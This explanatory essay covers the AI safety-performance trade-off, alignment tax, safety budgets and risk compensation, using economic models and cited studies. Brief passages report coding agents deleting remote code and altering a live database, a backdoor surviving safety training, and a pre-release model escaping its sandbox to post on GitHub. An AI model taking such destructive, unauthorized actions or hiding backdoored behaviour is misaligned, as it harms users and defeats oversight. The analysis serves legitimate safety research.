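# The safety-performance frontier: when technical progress makes AI developers choose more safety and when it buys speed

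## Safety, performance and the choice between them

A company that builds an AI system can often make it safer only by accepting lower capability, higher costs, or a later release. Researchers in AI governance call this the safety-performance trade-off. Technical work on safety reduces these sacrifices, but whether systems become safer depends on whether developers use the gain for more safety or for better performance and faster release.

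The research group Modeling Cooperation posed that doubt as a puzzle. In the puzzle, researchers find a way to make many AI systems, though not all, act on human values with little loss of performance, and they explain it to every company and government concerned. The question is why the systems that companies deploy several years later are just as risky as before. The puzzle introduced an interactive model of competition between AI companies. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets anyone change the model's settings. Under some settings, the companies use the whole breakthrough to make their systems more capable, and the risk stays the same. Under others, they have nothing left to gain from capability, and the breakthrough makes their systems safer.

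### The frontier

Safety, s, is the probability that a system as designed and deployed causes no disaster. Performance, p, is what the developer gains from the system if no disaster happens: capability, speed, low cost or breadth of use. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models an AI race with nearly the same pair, though it expresses safety as odds. The definition of safety includes deployment because the same technology can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose maker can enable the system only on highways or also on city streets.

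Coding agents are a more everyday case. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's own computer. The user can have it ask permission before each command, which is slow, or switch the questions off, which is fast but leaves nothing to stop the agent's mistakes from damaging the user's files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some mistakes from the company's internal log. One agent deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to alter a live database. Two other settings fall between these extremes. A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, but the user must configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous.

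A chart can show every possible setting, with safety on one axis and performance on the other. The frontier is the curve p = f(s), which gives the best performance p attainable at each level of safety s. It slopes down wherever more safety requires less performance. The performance a developer gives up to reach a given level of safety is the safety cost, which many authors call the alignment tax or safety tax.

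*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a geometric explanation of why safety and performance might conflict inside a single model. A language model turns what it processes into long lists of numbers, and a trait such as safety can be treated as a direction in the space of those numbers. If the direction that makes the model safer overlaps with the directions its abilities depend on, pushing along it disturbs those abilities, and the square of the overlap sets the rate at which added safety reduces performance. If the directions are at right angles, making the model safer does not reduce its performance. This explanation assumes that such traits correspond to straight directions.

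Developers sometimes stay below the frontier for years, even though another setting would give them more safety or more performance with no loss of the other. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users for permission by default, and they approved 97% of the requests. To test how well this human review worked, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one routine request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. Among business customers, users of auto mode also completed about 25% more code submissions.

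On those numbers, the old default was well inside the frontier, because another option was better on both safety and performance. But the evidence has limits. The testers worked in a test environment where they couldn't lose their own code, and the customers who adopted auto mode may already have been busier. Someone who reads every command carefully could also do better than the automatic check, which missed 17% of the overeager actions drawn from real sessions in Anthropic's earlier tests. Anthropic's engineers call the switch "arguably a regression" for that person. The old default was therefore a poor choice for the typical, tired user, though perhaps a good one for a careful user.

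Outside pressure, like inattention, can leave a company inside the frontier. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes companies that adopt safety measures mainly to calm their own staff, satisfy an outside assessor or comply with a law. Such a company picks the measures that win the most approval for the performance lost, which may not be the ones that improve safety most. A new safeguard that sacrifices less performance may then change nothing, because the company was not choosing measures for their safety.

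### How a developer chooses a point

The simplest frontier is p = 1 - s, where p is performance and s is safety, measured as the probability of avoiding disaster. Perfect safety then means zero performance, and full performance means certain disaster. If the developer gets p when it avoids disaster and nothing otherwise, its expected payoff is s × p, and it chooses the point on the frontier where that product is largest.

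The product of s and p is largest at s = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It is 0.24 at s = 0.4 or 0.6, and 0.21 at 0.3 or 0.7. The developer stops in the middle because the product depends on the proportional changes in s and p. At s = 0.3, adding 0.01 to s raises it by about 3.3% and lowers p, then 0.7, by only 1.4%, so the product rises. The gain shrinks with each further step. At s = 0.5, adding another 0.01 raises s by 2% and lowers p by 2%, so there is nothing more to gain. A developer's chosen safety is the level at which it settles, given the frontier, its aims and its rivals.

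The product is less artificial than it looks. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* gives an AI company the same kind of aim, the chance of survival multiplied by the value of what the company gets if it survives. OpenAI uses a product quite literally in training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward for its chatbot that multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for keeping to the safety policy. An answer that badly violates the policy earns zero however helpful it is, and a useless answer earns little however safe. (Safety there is a grade for one answer, so it measures something much narrower than the chance of disaster.)

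Accepting an even chance of disaster is absurd, and the figure comes from assuming a straight line and treating a disaster as a payoff of zero. Jensen and colleagues add a loss d that the developer suffers if disaster strikes. On the same line, the developer now maximises s × p - (1 - s) × d, and chosen safety becomes (1 + d)/2. If the loss is half the largest possible prize (d = 0.5), the developer chooses s = 0.75. At d = 1 the developer takes no risk and builds nothing. The rest of the argument depends on the developer weighing proportional gains against proportional losses, not on the particular number.

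### When the frontier moves

Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, K, which makes any given level of capability less dangerous. On the simple frontier, the risk of disaster, 1 - s, equals p. If a breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance, the risk becomes p/2 and the frontier becomes p = 2(1 - s). This gives a developer that stood at s = 0.5 and p = 0.5 new options, but doesn't determine which one it chooses. It can keep its performance and raise safety to 0.75, keep its safety and double performance to 1, or take some of each, such as s = 0.6 and p = 0.8.

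The developer that maximises s × p takes the whole gain as performance. Its new objective, 2s(1 - s), is twice the old one at every point, so it still peaks at s = 0.5. The puzzle therefore arises even with a single company and no rivals. Rivals add a further pull toward performance, which grows with contest sharpness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning the market or the race. However, a breakthrough that shifts the frontier in a different way can lead the same developer to choose more safety.

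The choice also depends on whether the developer has any use for more performance. Its performance limit is the point beyond which more capability is unavailable or worth nothing to it. Suppose this limit is p = 0.6 and the frontier is p = K(1 - s), where K is the strength of safety knowledge. As K rises from 1 to 1.2, the developer moves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6 and safety stays at s = 0.5. Further advances all go into safety, and s reaches 0.7 at K = 2 and 0.9 at K = 6. Modeling Cooperation found the same pattern in its richer model, where small advances may achieve nothing but large ones help. Surprisingly, it also found that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the limit. Passenger aviation seems to be near its limit. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that flying an airliner recklessly would gain passengers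 little beyond a cheaper ticket and the few minutes spent on the safety video.

Even a developer that eventually uses the whole safety gain to improve performance needs time to do so. Until the more capable system is ready, the existing one is safer.

OpenAI gained both safety and helpfulness by training with its product reward, at least on a fixed set of prompts. The company had trained earlier models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. One of them, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework compound but refused a bluntly worded request for the same information. The newer method judges the answer itself, penalises harmful detail according to its severity, and otherwise rewards help. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in training method. Human raters judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87%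 for the old method, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old one in 30%. GPT-5 also outscored o3, by 90% to 85% on safety and 56% to 32% on helpfulness, though these released models differ in many other ways. The comparisons do not measure whether a safer chatbot made the company readier to release more capable models.

The level of safety a developer chooses can also change when the frontier does not. Redwood Research distinguishes research that pushes the frontier out from efforts to raise a developer's "safety budget", the amount of usefulness it will sacrifice for safety. New evidence of danger or a threat by valued employees to quit might raise that budget.

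### Risk compensation, crowding out and moral hazard

Writers on this subject use three terms loosely, and for developers they describe different behaviour.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a given action has become safer, as the developer on the doubled frontier does. It can offset part of a safety improvement, all of it, or more than all of it. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback may be an example in AI, since it made chatbots more reliable and may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

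Crowding out means that a developer does less safety work of its own because others have done some. Suppose a company planned thirty units of safety work, and university researchers publish ten that it can use. If it cuts its own effort to twenty, the total is still thirty. The model is no safer or more capable, but the company has saved money. If the outside work arrives after the company has fixed its plans, all ten units add to the total.

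The term moral hazard is older than risk compensation or crowding out and comes from insurance. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* defines it as a lack of incentive to guard against risk when one is "protected from its consequences". In *Green Moral Hazards*, a history of arguments about technological fixes for environmental problems, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) distinguish moral hazard from risk compensation by who provides the protection. They use moral hazard when a government or an insurer shields the person who takes the risk, and prefer risk compensation when the same person buys the protection and takes the risk. They offer crowding out as a neutral alternative to risk compensation, but *Notes on risk compensation* treats the two as distinct, and that distinction is worth keeping for AI developers.

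Moral hazard can arise without any technical progress. Much of the damage from an AI disaster would be external harm, which falls on people other than the firm that made the choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason why companies may invest too little in safety. In the example above, a disaster cost of 0.5 led to s = 0.75. If half of that cost falls on outsiders, the developer counts only 0.25 and picks s = 0.625. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to several companies racing under a shared danger. With three equal rivals, each counts about a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

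Confusing the three leads to the wrong remedy. Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes would eliminate moral hazard, and the developer in the example would go back to 0.75, but it would still use safety gains to increase performance if it preferred to.

### Risk per use and total harm

A system can become safer per use yet cause more total harm, because people use it more. Suppose each use carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster and there are 100,000 uses. The chance of no disaster is about 90%. If the risk per use halves and use grows fourfold, that chance drops to about 82%. Since s describes the whole deployment, it has fallen even though each use is safer. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first machines, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

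Driverless cars show the same arithmetic, with a better result. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, counted 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas, over 220 million miles up to March 2026. An earlier Waymo update, at about 170 million miles, reported the same 82%. If the human crash rate held steady, Waymo's cars had been in nearly 30% more injury crashes by the later date. The added miles made roads safer where they replaced human driving, but caused extra harm where they were trips that nobody would otherwise have taken.

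For coding agents, the net effect on safety depends on how much more work people hand over once the agent stops interrupting them. Anthropic's testers let through about 86% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 11%. At those rates, agents in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through in total than with human approval. Longer unattended runs could offset some of that advantage.

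The size of each disaster can also change, and s does not measure this. *AI Safety* (2024) compares AI to a rock climber whose chalk gives her a better grip. The chalk makes a fall from any given height less likely, but it also lets her climb to heights from which a fall would kill her.

### Four views

Human review also ties safety to performance through the quality of the work. Autonomous reliability is how often an AI system is right with nobody checking it, and the catch rate is the share of its errors that human review finds and stops. Together they determine delivered reliability, which is how often the result that reaches the customer or the world is right. If an agent is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch and fix half of its errors, delivered reliability is 95%. If reviewers catch and fix only 13.6% of the errors, it is a little over 91%, not much better than the 90% without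 review.

As safety becomes easier to achieve, some people expect developers to choose more of it, while others expect them to use the gain for capability and speed. Some also argue that human oversight is worth the effort because it makes the delivered work more reliable, while others argue that reliable agents will leave human reviewers with nothing useful to do. The answers depend on the shape of the trade-off between safety and performance, how rivals react, and whether reviewers catch errors.

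## The case that cheaper safety makes developers choose more of it

People who expect safety research to make deployed systems safer usually argue from what developers want. They say that hardly anyone at an AI company prefers a dangerous system to a safe one, and that most would choose the safer system if it were as capable and ready as soon. In their view, developers turn down safety measures that reduce capability or delay release, so research that lessens these drawbacks leads developers to adopt measures they used to reject.

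### The alignment tax

The best-known name for the safety cost, the *alignment tax*, comes from Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Wiktionary, the phrase first appeared in a talk he gave in San Francisco in 2019, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano wanted an AI that is competent and robustly tries to do what he wants. If those two wishes conflict, the tax is the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

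Two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2017) had considered how much time alignment adds to a project in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He compared two projects to build a very advanced AI with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success, and the other cuts every corner. He proposed that the careful project takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, and asked readers to vote on the claim. If the reckless project needs two years, the careful one needs at least three, and if the reckless one needs ten, the careful one needs at least twelve.

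Christiano's tax covers less than the safety cost does. In *AI alignment landscape*, he applies it to giving an AI the right aims but not to making it competent, so it doesn't cover an agent that deletes files because it misread an instruction. The probability s includes failures of both aims and competence.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* summarises two ways Christiano saw to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them accept it together. The other is to reduce it, either by improving easily aligned methods until they compete with the rest or by making the methods already in use easier to align.

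OpenAI encountered the alignment tax in 2022, when using human feedback to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, made the model worse at some public language tests. Its researchers wanted to avoid such losses because a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable" (quoted in Wiktionary). *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that mixing some of the original kind of training back in greatly reduced the losses.

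Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) advises designers who face a conflict between safety and performance to "expand the Pareto frontier", which is another name for the curve p = f(s). The usual way is to take a safe design and improve its performance. For example, an agent that explains its reasoning in words people can follow may be slower than one that doesn't, and making it faster reduces what a developer gives up by choosing it. Sometimes the developer gives up nothing, as with models that write out their reasoning before answering, which perform better and are also easier to oversee.

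The DeepMind researchers also reject some safety measures because they would reduce performance too much. Some theorists have proposed agents that settle for any action above a set standard, or that pick at random from the highest-rated actions, because an agent that pursues its target less hard is less likely to exploit a flaw in it. The researchers expect such agents to perform so much worse in general that the added safety would not justify the loss. They are more hopeful about confining agents to well-defined tasks with limited resources, which "arguably doesn't leave too much value on the table". They advise measuring both the safety gain and the performance loss on tasks close to real use. This work doesn't show which design a company will choose once the safer one sacrifices less performance.

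### A budget for safety

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes that choice explicitly in the organization's June 8, 2026 post on efficient tradeoffs. In his model, a developer uses its safety budget on the measures that remove the most risk relative to the usefulness lost, where "usefulness" is his word for performance. Better safety technology corresponds to what Christiano calls reducing the tax, and a bigger budget corresponds to paying it. A small budget covers safeguards, while a very large one might mean not training or deploying a model whose risks the developer can't control.

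Suppose a developer accepts a slowdown of up to 10%. Measures A, B and C slow development by 4%, 5% and 12%, and these slowdowns are added together when measures are combined. The table compares three research results with the starting position.

| Research result | Cost of A, B, C | What the developer runs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4%, 5%, 12% | A and B | 9% |
| C becomes much cheaper | 4%, 5%, 1% | A, B and C | 10% |
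| C becomes somewhat cheaper | 4%, 5%, 6% | A, plus B or C | 9% or 10% |
| B becomes cheaper | 4%, 2%, 12% | A and B | 6% |

If research cuts the slowdown from C to 1%, the developer runs all three measures, which would have meant accepting a 21% slowdown without the research. If research cuts it only to 6%, the developer replaces B with C if C removes more risk. But if research instead cuts the slowdown from B to 2%, the developer still runs only A and B, because adding C would slow it down more than it accepts. Its total slowdown then falls by 3 percentage points.

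A saving therefore improves safety if it brings another measure within the budget. For example, a measure D that adds a 3% slowdown would bring the total to 12% if A and B kept their original slowdowns, so the developer leaves it out. Once B's slowdown falls to 2%, D fits. A developer with many measures that each add a small slowdown will turn most savings into safety, while one with a few that each add a large slowdown will often keep the savings as speed. Researchers can help most by reducing the slowdown from measures that developers would like to use but currently refuse. Doing the same for measures already in use helps less, although it may keep developers from dropping them if the budget shrinks.

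All of this depends on the budget staying at 10%. The developer that maximises s × p has no fixed budget, which is why it could use a whole breakthrough to increase performance. Shlegeris gives two explanations for where a budget might come from.

In one case, the developer shares the outsider's worries but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and would be dangerous in the lead. Its safety budget is the delay it can accept. In the other, the company cares less about the risks than some of its employees do. If those employees are valuable and might quit, the company may agree to changes up to some total burden and let them choose which. They will choose the changes that remove the most risk within that limit, and if one becomes less burdensome, they have every reason to ask for another. Making safety less burdensome increases it most directly in this second case, because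 the employees choosing the changes don't benefit from the speed the company would gain if they asked for fewer.

### Why more capable developers might spend more on safety

Shlegeris also argues that if extra progress is worth less to a developer the more progress there has already been, anything that makes the developer more powerful, including better capabilities, will lead it to spend more on safety.

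Suppose the first unit of progress in a year is worth 100 to the developer, the second 50, the third 33, and the nth 100/n. Adopting a safety measure is worth 15 but means giving up one unit of progress. A developer that can make five units would give up the fifth, which is worth 20, so it rejects the measure. With better tools, it can make ten units. The tenth is worth only 10, so it adopts the measure.

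The example works because the measure takes away a fixed amount of progress. A measure that slows all work by 10% takes away half a unit out of five or one unit out of ten, and the developer values either loss at about 10. The budget grows as a percentage only if the value of extra progress falls faster than it does here.

Shlegeris himself expects the effect to be weaker in practice than the simple argument suggests, because advances spread between AI companies. Products reveal them, employees change jobs, people talk at parties, and hackers steal. A developer whose budget is its lead over a competitor gains little room from an advance that the competitor soon has too. (Rivalry also limits what safety progress can do, since faster progress favours restraint in the model that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but does not eliminate the equilibrium in which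 both firms race.)

Larger models could also help if safety measures take up a smaller share of their resources. Canale defines the burden of a safety target as the effort needed to meet it, and asks how fast that burden grows with model size. If the budget grows in proportion to size and the burden grows more slowly, the target takes up a smaller share of the budget. Earlier studies pointed that way. They found that training on human feedback made models with fewer than about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) somewhat less capable but improved larger ones.

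Canale's own measurements are mixed. For one family of text classifiers, the computing needed to keep the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as size to the power 0.6, so a model ten times larger needed only about four times as much. In a pilot on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, while the effort for risky stated attitudes grew roughly with the square root of size. But both trends steepened towards proportional growth among the largest models, and the result for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was inconclusive. Canale makes no claim about leading models. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), studies of the alignment tax measure different things and together give no reason to assume that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

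### What the budget buys

A developer can time its work and test its models to find out how much a safeguard slows the work or reduces performance. It is far harder to establish how much danger the safeguard removes, and the budget model needs both figures. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the productivity of safety research "one number that nobody knows". Nobody has measured it as a reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but not as a number a regulator can use.

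Gan shows how much depends on it with a hypothetical regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay no step in capability by more than 12 months. The regulator can therefore use at most 12 months of delay for safety. Gan takes the other figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% over an 18-month rush to very advanced AI and at about 40% if the government caps each company's risk. Gan treats the cap as equivalent to a year's pause, which implies that each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. These figures are judgments, not estimates from data.

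On these assumptions, the final model without any safety research would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reaching the ceiling requires halving the danger about 5.8 times, which takes 17.2 months at 2.9 months per halving, even with all computing power used for safety. The deadline leaves 30 months, 18 for development and 12 for delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the judgments imply, the halvings would take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A rule that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling would delay it by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 at a quarter.

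The same model gives the optimistic view some support. If a regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than the model assumes, it could keep both promises while customers lost 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. If it could rule out only productivity below 69% of that level, customers would lose 13%. Better evidence about what safety research achieves makes safety cheaper, even if the research itself doesn't improve.

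### When the budget shrinks

The budget need not stay put when safety improves. If new evidence of danger can raise it, evidence of safety should lower it.

In the earlier example, the developer runs A, B and C after the slowdown from C has fallen to 1%. Its tests now look reassuring, and its managers decide that a total slowdown of 6% is enough. They can keep C with either A or B, but not all three, so they drop one measure, which is an example of risk compensation. The system is safer than it was before the breakthrough only if C removes more risk than the measure they drop.

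Cutting the safety budget can also be the right decision. Shlegeris suggests one could define safety as the chance that a developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes one. A developer that weighs the two equally should give up less usefulness once its own system is safer. Cutting the budget does harm when apparent risk has fallen further than actual risk, which can happen through AI training. In Canale's pilot, models had a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training removed it within 128 to 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger, but when the trainer did not, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. A developer in that position could mistakenly believe its model was safe and relax its precautions.

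### Developers that do not trade efficiently

The budget model also fails for companies that choose measures to please their staff, outside assessors or lawmakers. Shlegeris thinks this situation is plausibly more important than the one he models. Employees may hold opinions they haven't thought through. Assessors must focus on what they can justify to their audience. Lawmakers must choose measures in advance, partly by what outsiders can verify, while companies lobby to change the text. If outsiders can check A and B but not C, cutting the cost of C to 1% may change nothing, however much risk C would remove.

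A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would restore the efficient trade, because each company would look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Shlegeris doubts that governments will pass such a law and measure the risk honestly. He expects companies to impose takeover risks of something like 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a limit. If a company were assessed as under the cap, he would suspect the assessment. Gan's ceiling is a rule of this type, and Gan acknowledges that the model idealises both enforcement and the measurement of danger.

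Shlegeris still thinks the model is right for the hurried developer that shares the outsider's concerns, and for a company that concedes a fixed amount to people who understand the risks. He thinks it also applies to the few safety-minded employees who can get a company to adopt techniques that sacrifice little performance, and that these employees are reasonably likely to achieve real reductions in risk. In other cases, he would judge a measure by how hard it is to get a company to adopt it, which depends on how much performance it sacrifices, how easy the request is to explain, who happens to like it and whether anyone can check compliance. He has also become less enthusiastic about relying on techniques that sacrifice little performance, and more interested in pushing companies to accept larger sacrifices.

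## The case that developers spend safety gains on capability and speed

A developer with a fixed safety budget adopts more safeguards as they become cheaper. Other developers may instead decide how much danger to accept in exchange for a more capable system. In *Notes on risk compensation* (Effective Altruism Forum, May 2024), the economist Philip Trammell models how such a developer responds to better safety research. In the case he considers more typical, the research leads to more disasters, even though the developer has no rivals and knows exactly how dangerous its system is.

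### One developer without rivals

The developer chooses a level of capability, c, which includes how widely it deploys the system. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so each extra unit is worth as much as the last. The chance of no disaster is e^(-c/K), where K is safety knowledge. This chance is 1 when c = 0 and falls as capability rises, and the larger K is, the more slowly it falls. A disaster leaves the developer with nothing. Without one, the developer gets c + b, where b is how much better life without the system is than the disaster. (Trammell's own letters are C for c, S for K and k for b.) Its expected payoff is therefore:

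(c + b) × e^(-c/K)

A small increase in capability raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/(c + b) and lowers the second at a proportional rate of 1/K. The developer adds capability until the two rates are equal, so the best choice is c = K - b, which makes the chance of no disaster e^(-(1 - b/K)). If K is no larger than b, adding any capability loses more than it gains, so the developer builds nothing.

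The table shows that chance for three values of b, with the chosen capability beside it.

| Safety knowledge | b = -1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.14 (c = 2) | 0.37 (c = 1) | 1.00 (c = 0) |
| K = 2 | 0.22 (c = 3) | 0.37 (c = 2) | 0.61 (c = 1) |
| K = 4 | 0.29 (c = 5) | 0.37 (c = 4) | 0.47 (c = 3) |

When b = 0, the developer thinks life without the system would be as bad as the disaster. It raises capability in step with safety knowledge, so the chance of no disaster stays at 0.37 however much researchers learn. When b = 1, the developer would rather go without the system than suffer the disaster. At K = 1 it builds nothing, so no disaster can happen. As K rises to 2 and then 4, the chance of no disaster drops to 0.61 and then 0.47. Between K = 2 and K = 4, c + b has to double from 2 to 4 while b stays at 1, so capability triples from 1 to 3. More safety knowledge makes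 disaster less likely only if b is negative, meaning that the developer would rather suffer the disaster than go without the system.

These figures come from the curve Trammell picked and are not estimates of any real danger, but other curves produce the same pattern. With the straight frontier p = K(1 - s) and a disaster loss (the equivalent of b) of 0.5, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.75 at K = 1 and 0.625 at K = 2. A commenter on Trammell's post objected that some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe, whereas on his curve safety falls as soon as capability rises. Trammell replied with a curve that is flat at first, 1 - c²/K. With b = 0, the developer then chooses a two-thirds chance of no disaster whatever K is. With b = 1, the chance falls from 0.89 at K = 1 to 0.81 at K = 4, a milder drop.

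### A price cut on capability

Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. To get people to eat more carrots, the government pays for better carrot farming, and land that used to grow one carrot now grows 1.2. Carrots become cheaper, so the shopper will probably buy at least as many as before, but her potato purchases could rise or fall. If she sees the two vegetables as much the same, she switches to carrots and buys fewer potatoes. If she wants them in a fixed ratio for a stew, she spends some of the savings on more potatoes.

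Capability corresponds to the carrots and the chance of no disaster to the potatoes. Doubling K lets the developer have twice the capability at any given chance of no disaster, just as halving the price of carrots lets the shopper buy twice as many for the same money. Safety research is therefore what Trammell calls "carrot-farming technology", and a government should fund it if it wants more capability. A developer with b = 0 gets nothing unless it has some of both goods, so when K rises it does best by choosing more capability and the same safety. A developer with b above 0 still gets some value at c = 0. It treats the two goods more like substitutes, so when K rises it gives up some safety for more capability.

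Safety research tends to push developers toward more capability, though it doesn't have to. A system with no capability is already perfectly safe, so research can only improve safety at higher levels of capability. The main exception is a developer near its performance limit, for which research mostly reduces the performance it must give up for safety.

The developer's choice is correct by its own standards. With b = 1, its expected payoff rises from 1.00 at K = 1 to 1.21 at K = 2 and 1.89 at K = 4. It accepts a higher risk of disaster because the benefit grows faster than the risk. Suppose an outsider values the system as much as the developer does but has more to lose, with b = 3. The outsider's expected payoff is 3.0 while the developer builds nothing, 2.4 at K = 2 and 2.8 at K = 4. Safety research leaves the outsider worse off at both levels, and the outsider recovers the loss only at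 higher levels of K.

One commenter doubted that developers and safety researchers differ in this way, arguing that it would be hard to tell the two groups apart by their preferences over safety and capability alone, and that they really disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell answered that he could guess better than chance, because someone who mainly wants great things in the next few decades, for people alive today, will accept more risk than someone who cares about the distant future. He agreed that disagreement about the facts could well be the bigger cause. But the logic of compensation hardly changes if the two sides' estimates of AI's danger differ only by a constant factor.

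### Whether anyone is holding back

The leading comment on Trammell's post raised a different objection. The commenter argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that fear of disaster keeps a developer well short of what it would otherwise build. The commenter saw no such restraint in 2024 and thought there might never be any, with the world going "full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". In that case, developers have no restraint to relax, and safety research simply makes their systems safer.

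Trammell uses heroin to illustrate strong restraint. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but people use it far less, largely because it is so dangerous. It also kills fewer people. Trammell expects that if someone made heroin as safe as alcohol, it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people.

On AI, Trammell mostly agreed with the commenter. He wrote that even the most advanced systems at the time were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns did little to constrain developers. He expected this to change once a successful system could offer something close to utopia and a failed one could cause a catastrophe. A developer would then have much more to gain from going further but also a much stronger reason to wait, so safety research could lead to a large increase in capability.

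Events have come closer to meeting his condition. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI announced in July 2026 that one of its models was behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the company paused that model. Pausing a model is restraint, and research that shortens the pause brings the release forward. But this pause is weak evidence about the whole industry, because a company can stop one model for repairs and still develop others as fast as its computing power allows.

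The restraint can also apply to particular problems. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, published by the cryptographer Wei Dai in November 2025, distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers understand from those that are obscure or fall in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to allow deployment until the legible problems appear to be solved, but they may well deploy with illegible ones unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay deployment while the illegible ones remain. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe.

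The argument holds only if leaders refuse to deploy a system with a danger they can see. If competition would push them to deploy it anyway, solving the problem makes the system safer without speeding up deployment. Whether Dai's worry or the commenter's reassurance applies to a given problem at a given company depends on how much known risk its leaders will accept.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, separates three things that help people develop advanced AI safely: progress on safety, evaluation of risks, and restraint in building capability. He treats restraint as a goal of its own. In Trammell's model, progress on safety reduces restraint, so someone who assumes that restraint stays the same as safety research advances will overestimate how much safer the world has become.

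The leading commenter also argued that if developers do hold back, the most dangerous developer will be the one that underestimates the risk most, because it will press ahead while the others wait. Much technical safety work, the commenter said, makes such an outlier less likely by helping people reach a shared understanding of the risks. Trammell welcomed the point and said that fear of compensation could be a reason to keep safety work focused on building that understanding.

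### Delays and misjudged risk

Developers take time to respond to safety research. Suppose b = 1 and K doubles from 2 to 4. Until the developer builds a more capable system, capability stays at c = 1 and the chance of no disaster rises from 0.61 to 0.78. It drops to 0.47 only when capability reaches 3. This delay is one reason Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, despite his model. It also makes compensation hard to detect. A researcher who sees no faster releases in the month after publishing a safety paper has learned little about the paper's long-run effect.

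A developer that always overestimates safety knowledge by a factor of two takes far more risk, but the pattern stays the same. With b = 1, raising K from 2 to 4 lowers its chance of avoiding disaster from 0.22 to 0.17, compared with a fall from 0.61 to 0.47 for a well-informed developer.

Misjudging the size of an improvement changes the outcome more. A developer with b = 0 normally keeps the chance of no disaster at 0.37. If K doubles from 1 to 2 and the developer thinks it has quadrupled, it sets c = 4, and the chance falls to 0.14. If K quadruples and the developer notices only a doubling, it sets c = 2, and the chance rises to 0.61. Research therefore does harm when developers overestimate its effect, and does more good than it appears to when they underestimate it. A commenter concluded that people should speak up when a safety measure has achieved much less than its reputation suggests,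 and Trammell agreed.

### Work that companies would have done anyway

Trammell's model deliberately omits crowding out. In the version above, outsiders do all the safety work and the developer chooses only capability. In a fuller version, the developer also chooses how much safety work to do after seeing what others have done, so it can respond to outside research by doing less of its own.

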